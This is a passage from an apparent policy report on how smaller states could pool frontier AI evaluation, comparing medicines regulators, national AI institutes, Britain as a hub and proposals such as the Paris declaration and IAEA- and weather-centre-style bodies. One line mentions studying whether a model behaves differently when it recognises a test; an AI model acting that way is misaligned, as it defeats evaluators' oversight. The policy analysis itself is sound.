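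The regulators are still working on the arrangement. An Australian review in 2025 recommended that they set up a formal governance group and better align how much risk each agency will tolerate. The five agencies held workshops on harmonising their procedures between April and September 2026, nearly two decades after the consortium began. They are also building a common digital platform, according to MHRA's *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing* (2026). AI institutes that want to divide their work can expect to spend years learning how to do it.

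### Two assessments in the EU

The EU divides the work on medicines differently. For each new medicine, a committee of the European Medicines Agency appoints two of its members, from different countries, as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each leads a separate scientific evaluation with a team from their national agency, as EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision* explains. They then send both reports to the rest of the committee for comment, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. In the end, the Commission grants one authorisation for the whole Union. *From integration to exclusion* (2019) analyses this procedure in detail.

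The EU shares the decision as well as the work, and it pays for a second full evaluation. This costs more than having someone check the first report, but a person who reads only that report may not realise that something is missing.

The AI Office could probably use this method without a change in the law, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to test a model. It could ask French and German testers to evaluate the same model separately and then show both reports to the AI Board. Germany's institute might refuse, though, since developers could start to see it as part of the regulator. Estonia's small unit would find two independent reports easier to judge than one, because it could concentrate on the points where they differ.

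### Could AI institutes do the same?

Medicines regulators can rely on each other because they have similar standards, receive the same evidence, respect each other's competence and can legally share confidential information. AI institutes only partly meet these conditions.

The lack of agreed pass marks for AI tests is the least serious obstacle to relying on another state's results. A regulator has to approve or refuse a medicine, whereas UK AISI doesn't declare any model safe. But a state that relies on a British result can set its own threshold. Using the same report, Estonia might warn its hospitals if a model completes The Last Ones even once in ten attempts, while Germany might wait for three successes.

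They do need a common method. Otherwise the choice of tester can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, as the reading-test scores in the Network's pilot showed. The legal terms vary too. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample don't define general-purpose AI, so two states could disagree about whether a rule applies to the model in the report.

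Getting the same evidence is harder. A pill in Zurich has the same ingredients as the one in the clinical trials, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards after an institute has tested it. UK AISI also tests versions without safeguards, which hospitals can't buy. Even the Access regulators don't jointly review most later changes to a medicine, and later changes to an AI model may matter as much as the original model.

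If there is a 20% chance each month that the developer changes something that would alter a finding, the chance that the finding still holds is 26% after six months (0.8⁶) and 17% after eight, about as long as an Access review takes. An AI institute can't take that long. If it has two weeks to test a model and gives its partners the same share of that time for checking as Access does, they get about three days. Only people who already have clearance and know the test could do anything useful in three days.

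Institutes could make old findings safer to use by stating the exact version they tested, which safeguards were on, and a date after which nobody should rely on the result. They could also copy a form from Access, which requires a company that sends different evidence to different regulators to list the differences in a table. A developer could list the differences between the version an institute tested and the version on sale in the same way.

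The competence a state needs depends on whether it relies on others' results or wants others to rely on its own. Swiss law lets the regulator use decisions from countries whose control of medicines is equivalent to Switzerland's, and Britain has accepted EU approvals since Brexit without requiring the EU to do the same. Similarly, Estonia could rely on UK AISI if it had a few people who could read the reports critically. UK AISI would have no reason to rely on a new Estonian institute until it had seen that institute's work. The Network's exercises could give it that opportunity, since an institute learns a good deal about its partners by reading their logs.

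Confidentiality is the biggest obstacle. Swissmedic explains that the Access regulators work through bilateral confidentiality agreements and memoranda, and five regulators form only ten pairs. More importantly, the drug company itself gives its confidential data to every regulator, so when the Australian agency sends its report to the Swiss one, the Swiss already have the data behind it. By contrast, an AI developer may give an unreleased model to UK AISI alone, which then can't share what it learns without asking the developer.

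The agreement between UK AISI and a developer could name in advance the partner institutes that may read the report, and set how soon and in what form they receive it. A developer might agree more readily to sharing with three named institutes with cleared staff than to a general right to share.

Drug companies accept all this because they can't sell a medicine without approval. AI developers need no approval, so a joint evaluation offers them much less. They might welcome one that replaced several requests, but institutes without legal powers couldn't make them wait for the result.

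Most of these difficulties don't arise with open-weight models, because every institute can test the same file and share the results freely. When a model like Kimi K3 appears, Britain could test its hacking ability, Singapore could test its safeguards in several languages, and Canada could check both reports. Each government would then decide what to tell its own hospitals and companies.

### What the mid-sized institutes are good at

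A division of labour works best if the partners have different strengths. The institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have begun to develop them, though more by circumstance than by agreed plan.

Singapore's institute has the most distinct focus. It grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University and led the Network's work on languages and on agents that handle money and private data. It has also written about testing finished products instead of the models inside them. This focus suits a country that buys its AI from abroad and has four official languages. It would also suit most other smaller states, where hospitals also buy finished products.

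Japan's institute is part of a government agency for information technology and coordinates the work of several ministries. It has published guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, so one of its strengths is turning research into instructions that companies can follow. It also contributed the Japanese part of the language tests, and few institutes elsewhere could have caught the automated judge's mistakes in Japanese.

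South Korea placed its institute inside a large public laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. In the joint tests, it mostly examined how settings affect results. South Korea has an AI law that binds developers, so its institute may learn how to produce evidence that a regulator can use, which the other institutes can't learn.

Canada's strength is its universities. Much of its institute's programme funds outside research, including through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that has supported AI scientists for decades. Funding outside research is a good way to study difficult long-term questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but it is less useful when a developer wants comments on a model within about a week.

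Australia has the newest of the five institutes and hasn't clearly chosen a speciality. According to the blog hey.paris, its early job advertisements covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, manipulation of information, and wider risks to society. That range is about as broad as UK AISI's programme, though the Australian institute started with A$29.9 million. The blog suggests questions that no foreign institute is likely to answer, such as how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and Australian rules.

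These strengths overlap in places but leave gaps. Several institutes work on languages and agents, but none of the Network's published joint exercises was mainly about biology, where tests are expensive and the results are dangerous to share. If the institutes all specialise in what is easy to publish, they will still depend on Britain and the United States to test for the most worrying risks. An agreed division of labour would have to assign the unpopular subjects to someone, and probably include payment for taking them on.

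Specialising also carries a risk. If Singapore alone tests safeguards in Malay and then cuts its budget, no one else will have the staff to take over quickly. Access can share a review among two to five regulators, so the others can continue if one is busy. AI institutes could get similar protection if each subject had a lead institute and a second one that checked its work and knew how to run the tests.

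### Does a partner need something to offer?

The same blog argues that international cooperation "requires something to offer", and that Australia needs a niche because willingness to take part isn't enough. This sounds discouraging for Estonia, which can't hope to test AI systems on hacking or biology better than Britain.

A partner can be useful without being the best at anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that UK AISI needs 10 days for a hacking test and 15 days for a test of safeguards in several languages, while Singapore needs 60 and 20. UK AISI is faster at both, but doing both alone takes it 25 days. If Singapore does the language test, UK AISI spends 10 days plus the time it takes to check Singapore's work. That saves it 10 days if checking takes 5, and nothing if checking takes 15 or more. This is comparative advantage with the time spent checking included. A small institute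 therefore becomes a better partner by doing careful work that others can check quickly, even if the work itself takes longer.

Partners can contribute things other than tests. Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks on its government, banks and media in 2007 and has studied attackers closely since then. It could tell UK AISI which steps of an attack are hard for real criminals, which would make the simulations more realistic. It could also let testers find out whether a warning based on their results gets hospitals to install updates, which they can't learn from a simulation.

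How much a state must offer in return depends on what it wants. Anyone can read UK AISI's published findings without contributing anything. Joint work requires a fairly small contribution, as Kenya's part in the Network's tests showed. Partners who want logs, detailed methods or a place for one of their staff take up an institute's time, and the blog's argument is strongest for these requests.

It is weaker still for results on unreleased models, because Britain needs the developer's permission to share them. An excellent Estonian language test would make Britain more willing to share, but wouldn't by itself persuade the developer to give permission.

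### Britain as a hub

If Britain has the best access and the most experienced testers, smaller states could use it as a hub, each making an arrangement with Britain instead of with one another.

Britain has shown some interest in this. In April 2026, soon after UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She promised guidance on evaluation for July, and the Network issued some that month. She also insisted that none of this would weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

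On 12 November, the AI ministers of Britain and Norway, Kanishka Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* in Oslo. The Cabinet Office has published the full text, which covers evaluation as well as computing, defence, research, governance and other technologies. UK AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body, are to share best practices on security, testing and evaluation, partly through the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. They are also to exchange knowledge about what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, and explore other practical cooperation.

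The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and everything in it depends on available resources. It doesn't mention test logs, unreleased models, staff exchanges or deadlines for warnings. The Access procedures, by contrast, specify who reviews what and in how many days. Norway has a useful, friendly contact in London but can't yet rely on it when a dangerous model appears.

The promise to exchange knowledge about capabilities could still be the valuable part. It is broad enough to cover a private warning that a model due for release next week can attack industrial controllers, but Britain could also fulfil it by holding a seminar twice a year.

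Little is publicly known about what Britain's partners receive. They get methods, free software and published results, but these are available to everyone. Being a named partner doesn't seem to bring access to models. Kendall mentioned Germany as a partner in April, but Germany's BSI still hadn't tested Mythos in late October. Britain may have shared its findings with German officials privately, but it couldn't give them access to the model.

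Medicines also have a hub, Project Orbis, which shows what Britain lacks. Several countries review cancer medicines at the same time as the American regulator, which leads the work. In Switzerland in 2025, Orbis was faster than Access, though only two medicines went through Orbis. In the survey by Geraci and colleagues, 70 of the 108 company branches saw a benefit in making Access more like Orbis. Others preferred Access because its timetable was more predictable and it divided the work properly.

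Orbis centres on the American regulator, whose approval companies want most. By the same logic, the US government would be the natural hub for AI evaluation because it can see American models first, but it has been restricting who else sees them. Britain is the best available substitute, though its access to American models also depends on US consent.

### When the hub loses access

A hub's setbacks also affect its partners. When UK AISI lost access to the newest American models in September 2026, it could no longer warn anyone else about them. No arrangement with the UK could have prevented that, and a partner with no other source would have had to wait until UK AISI regained access.

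The chance that a partner gets a useful early warning is a × s × u, where a is the chance that the hub can test the model, s is the chance that it then shares the finding in time, and u is the chance that the partner understands it and acts. If a is 0.8, s is 0.5 and u is 0.9, the partner gets a useful warning 36% of the time. A firm promise from Britain that raised s to 0.8 would increase that to 58%. Adding a second hub with the original odds instead would increase it to 59%, provided the two succeeded or failed independently. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a clearer agreement with one hub can be worth about as much as a second hub, and it may well be easier to get.

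Two hubs wouldn't be fully independent, because an American order could stop both. Norway is outside the EU but close to it, so it still has reason to build contacts in Brussels as well as London.

If the hub's access ends, its partners will immediately stop getting early warnings, though old test results will remain useful for some months. Knowledge of how to design a test, run it and notice its faults lasts for years, and Norwegian staff could use it on open-weight models the next day. So the modest promise to share best practices is more valuable than it looks, as long as Norway sends people who will do some testing when they get home.

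To be able to rely on the statement, Norway could ask Britain for a short working agreement. It would name the officials on each side, specify which data accompany a score, and commit UK AISI to ask each developer, before testing starts, for consent to send Norway a brief warning. It would also require Britain to tell Norway promptly if it loses access to a developer's models, because Norwegian officials might otherwise take Britain's silence to mean that the latest model is harmless.

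## Proposals for a new shared institution

Norway's joint statement with Britain gives it one partner, and Britain can lose its access to models without warning. Several governments and researchers want a larger institution that many states would own together. Their proposals range from regional cooperation to a UN body, so it helps to compare them on the same five questions.

| Proposal | Who would belong | Who would pay | What it could test | How it would get models | Who would act |
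|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | 11 Southeast Asian states | Unclear | No frontier testing in the 2025 plan | No arrangement | Each government |
| Middle-power coalition discussed in Canada | Undecided, but not the US or China | Not stated | Not stated | Joint pressure on developers | Not stated |
| Oxford-led blueprint | Mid-sized economies | The participating states | Mainly the model they build | They would own it | The participating states |
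| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | Potentially all UN members | Not stated | Frontier models before release | Developers would grant access | The body would convene states |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | No new body; open to more signatories | Not stated | Hacking, weapons and loss of control, through existing evaluators | Developers' voluntary support | National authorities |

Heads of government signed the last two, and neither text mentions a budget.

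### Regional plans without frontier testing

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has the most developed regional plan outside the EU. Malaysia promoted an AI safety network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025, and ASEAN's leaders endorsed the network that October. The network is meant to help officials share knowledge, train staff and align their approaches to safety, but its remit doesn't include testing frontier models.

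The network could still be useful for evaluation, because Singapore already has an institute that tests safeguards in Malay and other languages. If Singapore supplied the tests and Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam supplied people to check translations and grade answers, the region could test released models without founding a laboratory. Access to models before release would be much harder to get, because ASEAN's members have very different relations with the United States and China, and a developer would have to trust whoever received the results in all eleven member states.

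The Nordic and Baltic states do not jointly test frontier AI models. New Nordics AI, a centre that the Nordic Council of Ministers helped to launch in 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI in business and public services. But the region would be a good place for a shared evaluator. Its eight states, which have about 34 million people in total, are all NATO allies, and this should make the US government less nervous than it would be about a group of 27 or 190 states.

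If the eight countries split the cost of the €20 million institute from the earlier example equally, each would pay €2.5 million a year. If they paid in proportion to national income, Estonia would pay about 2%, a little over €400,000, and Sweden about €6 million. Sweden would then pay almost a third of the cost but might have only one vote in eight, so it would probably want a larger say or to host the headquarters.

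The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, which covers skills, data, infrastructure and governance but does not set up testing of frontier models. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by a group of mostly African researchers, proposes an African AI safety institute and testing in more than 25 African languages, but the proposal has no government budget. Latin American governments have held regional meetings on AI ethics and governance since 2023, and Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a language model built with partners across the region. Neither effort is a plan to test companies' frontier models.

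### Middle powers, with or without Washington

In June 2026, four days after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, people working on AI policy met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers wanted "middle powers", perhaps led by Canada, to create their own authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada alone has too little leverage.

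The meeting's rules kept most speakers anonymous, and the account includes no details of how the institution would be funded, what tests it would run or how it would get models. One speaker had met people at the big American developers who didn't trust their own government and so wanted middle powers to step in. That may be true, but employees who privately favour foreign oversight can't hand over their company's models.

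That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind put forward a rival plan for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. A coalition that included the United States might get early access to models, but on American terms. One without it could choose its own tests but might have few models to run them on. The Canadian debate didn't settle which of these a smaller state should prefer.

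*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that by September, Carney was talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no legal power. Its members agree on standards for banks, apply them at home and review one another's progress. This works fairly well because the members include the authorities that supervise the world's largest banks, above all the American authorities. An AI board without the United States could agree on excellent standards, but it would lack the authorities best placed to apply them to frontier developers.

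Canada's renewed partnership with Britain is smaller and more concrete. *Great Britain* (St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026) reports that the two governments have promised to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They may share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. If a middle-power coalition grew out of this arrangement, the United States would have access to its channel for sensitive reports, but Estonia and Kenya initially would not.

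The Oxford-led *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries build a model together. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), it warns that countries without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them face a choice between "dependence and weakness". Joint development would help with evaluation because the members' testers could have the weights, the training records and every version of the model without asking a foreign company. They would also learn a lot about how such models go wrong. But they couldn't determine from tests of their own model what the next American one could do to their power grids.

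### The September call for an international body

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include two Finns and the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries and the Commission. The countries include Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states (all but Lithuania and Sweden).

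News reports differ on whether France signed. It isn't on the Finnish list, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) says that France, Britain, India, the United States and China hadn't signed a few days later. Five of the Network's ten members are on the list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president.

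The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
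- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders call for "mandatory" tests, but they are asking companies to bind themselves and don't promise to pass a law requiring the tests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no UN agency, no technical thresholds and no compulsory testing regime. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the statement, but governments would still have to negotiate all three.

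"Enable verification" is also vague. It could mean that the institution runs its own tests, certifies other testers, or only writes rules for checking developers' claims. Running tests requires a laboratory with models to test, while a few dozen good specialists could probably handle the other two tasks.

Suppose the members agree to meet if a model completes The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company, in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still trigger the meeting 37% of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it 17% of the time. The members can cheaply reduce these errors by running more attempts. With 80 attempts and a threshold of 40 successes, the 40% model would trigger the meeting less than 5% of the time, and the computing would cost about $80,000 on the earlier assumptions.

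The states would then need someone to run the test. If UK AISI tested an unreleased model, it would need the developer's permission to share the result with them. If the developer ran the test, the alarm would depend on the developer's own report. Once the states had met, they would have no shared power to act, so Estonia might warn its hospitals while Kenya restricted the model in its ministries. An early meeting could still be very useful for defence, even if nobody could delay the release.

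### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt on 9 November, with about fifty participants in Paris and by video. His office, the Élysée, published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call as groundwork. This time developers signed too, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

The official lists of states differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and notes that the list "is being updated". The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

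The Dutch list matches France plus the countries whose leaders took part, as named in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which draws on a French communiqué. So either the three signed late or someone confused attending with signing. Britain's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), records that the prime minister joined the call and offered UK AISI's expertise, but doesn't mention a signature. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, however, counts Japan as a signatory. Estonia isn't on either list, and ABC Color names no EU representative among the participants, although the EU has the only shared evaluator with legal powers.

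The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They recognise that the Network can help make methods and results comparable, but they don't create a new body. On early warning, they recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They haven't agreed to set one up, so a smaller state shouldn't rely on it.

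The Dutch and French versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. This may be an editing slip, but it matters because a shared evaluator would depend on verification.

The developers' promise on access is very weak. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets UK AISI test its models could argue that it complies without changing anything. The declaration gives Finland or Sierra Leone no new right of access to models.

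The agreement to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, in a repository open to everyone, is more useful for a small state. If every report gave the model version, the safeguards, the token limit and the number of attempts in the same order, a five-person unit in Tallinn could compare two models in an afternoon. The signatories could start next month with reports they already have, but they would first have to settle how flexible the template should be, which is one of the Network's open questions.

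The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no enforcement power, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about the safety promises, but the declaration’s repository could succeed anyway, because it needs an editor and a small budget more than a regulator.

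### What atomic inspectors can do

People who want an international AI institution often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build nuclear weapons, and the treaty requires each of them to sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Each state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors then visit to check the records, measure samples, and install seals and cameras.

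The core of this is simple bookkeeping. The missing material is M = B + R − S − E, where B is the stock at the beginning of a period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped, and E is what inspectors find at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 515 kg, they have to decide whether measurement errors could explain the missing 5 kg. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb.

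The sum works because plutonium can't be in two places at once. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who counts models learns very little. Computing power is a better candidate for this kind of accounting, because data centres are large and training a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks. Inspectors could compare the chips' recorded use with the training runs the owner declared. This might reveal a secret training run, but inspectors would need a separate evaluation to find out whether the resulting model can attack a power grid.

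The larger problem is that inspectors need the consent of the countries they inspect. The IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear plants because that country agreed to it by treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The United States and China also host nearly all frontier AI developers, so an AI version of the IAEA would have to focus on the kind of state that the IAEA inspects least. If only the 20 countries that signed the September call joined, its inspectors would have strong rights in those countries but find almost no frontier models there.

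A treaty doesn't guarantee access either. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection, later expelled the inspectors, and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given a valuable early warning, but acting on it was up to the UN Security Council, where any of the same five nuclear powers can veto action.

The IAEA sends dust samples from inspected sites to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so that the analysts don't know where a sample came from. AI evaluators could copy this practice without a treaty. A shared body could remove the developer's name from a set of test logs and have two national institutes grade them. An experienced tester might still recognise a model by its style, but a grader under political pressure would find it harder to favour one company.

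### What weather forecasters share

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a closer match for smaller states that want to save money and still make their own judgements. Its convention came into force in 1975, and members pay according to national income. Its 23 member states include Estonia, and it already includes countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.

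The centre in Reading does work that would be wasteful for each of its 23 member states to do separately. It runs a large supercomputer, employs researchers, and calculates a global forecast several times a day, which it sends to each national weather service. Many services feed the results into a finer model of their own region. The central forecast supplies the conditions at the region's edges, and the local model calculates what happens over particular valleys and coasts. National forecasters then decide whether to issue a storm warning, and the centre has no authority over national responses such as closing roads.

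A shared evaluation centre could build the expensive simulations, run them on new models, and send members the scores and logs. Estonia's unit would add the secret details of its grid at home and decide whom to warn, roughly as a national weather service does with the central forecast. Germany could do much more at home and still save the cost of duplicating the centre's work.

The weather centre also deals sensibly with two earlier worries. Its staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, which helps it hire. Its headquarters are in England, its supercomputer is in Bologna and it has another office in Bonn, so a quarrel with one host wouldn't stop all its work.

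But an evaluation centre would need permission from developers and their home states to test closed models, whereas weather services need none to observe the atmosphere and have exchanged their observations freely for generations. The evaluation centre could begin with open-weight models, as Germany's institute can, and build up a record. It would also need more secrecy. A weather centre can send the same data to every member at once, because a storm forecast does no harm if it reaches the wrong people. An evaluation centre that found a way to attack a controller would first have to tell the states that use it.

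Forecasters also learn quickly whether they were wrong, because a ten-day forecast can be compared with the weather ten days later. The forecasting centre publishes how accurate its forecasts are. But if an evaluator warns that a model can attack hospitals, and the hospitals then repair their systems, nobody will know how bad the attack would have been. Members could instead test the evaluation centre by planting a known weakness in a simulated network and checking whether its staff notice that a model can exploit it.

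None of the proposals in the table takes this form. An institution that did would suit Estonia and Norway better than a UN body with a broader remit and weaker access, and the eight Nordic and Baltic states could start one on their own.

### Slowness and American opposition

New institutions take years to set up. The founders of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts signed its convention in 1973, and it issued its first regular forecasts in 1979. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953. It opened in 1957, and its current inspection methods developed over the following decades. AI tests go out of date within about a year, so a treaty body that opened in 2032 would have to replace nearly every test its founders had planned to use.

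Both global texts address this by building on what exists: the September call on "existing international mechanisms" and the Paris declaration on the Network. This works well for methods. A group of states could also lend ten people to an existing institute now and negotiate the treaty later. UK AISI grew from a taskforce into an institute in seven months, though it answered to only one government.

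The day after the September launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States didn't sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raises the question of how effective the commitments can be without broader support.

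Supporters have several ways around this, but none of them is very reliable. Macron approached the companies directly and got two of the leading American developers to sign. Their promise has some value in normal circumstances, but the June directive showed that Washington can overrule a willing company.

ChannelNews reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, speaking to the Security Council in September, suggested starting with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that let states see what frontier models can do. Washington and Beijing might accept a narrow ban, but a system that gave foreign governments a view of American models is much closer to what Trump rejected.

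Britain prefers to work through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Both the United States and China are members, so an agreement there would cover the states that matter most for access. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. Norway, which launched the September call, isn't a member, and Estonia is represented only through the EU. If Britain's approach succeeds, many smaller states will get rules that others negotiated for them.

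### Who would benefit

Poorer countries have reason to suspect that a shared institution would mostly serve richer ones. Rich members would have the staff to use its findings, the money to repair their systems and probably most of the senior posts. The September call tries to address this worry by asking for trusted evaluation in every region, and it says that oversight shouldn't widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

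The contribution itself could be affordable for small states. If a global institution cost €100 million a year and used the UN's normal scale, the poorest members would pay the minimum share of 0.001%, or €1,000. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%, so if neither joined, everyone else's share would rise by about 72%. The poorest members would then pay about €1,700, and Estonia would still pay well under €100,000. Germany and the other large contributors would pay most of the cost and would have the usual incentive to free ride.

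The cost of using the findings is a bigger obstacle than the membership fee. Sierra Leone would need money to replace any vulnerable equipment and a small national unit to read the reports, and the unit alone would cost hundreds of times as much as the fee. Several West African states could share a unit, or the institution could pay for one from richer members' contributions. The IAEA similarly trains scientists and supplies equipment for nuclear medicine and farming in poorer countries, which is one reason these countries value belonging to an agency that also inspects them.

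An evaluation needs more than funding to be trusted. Kenya's government may consider UK AISI competent and still wonder whether Britain would publish a finding that embarrassed an American company. It would find the results much more persuasive if Kenyan testers had helped design the test and read the logs. An international institution could give those testers permanent posts, while the Network depends on what each member can spare.
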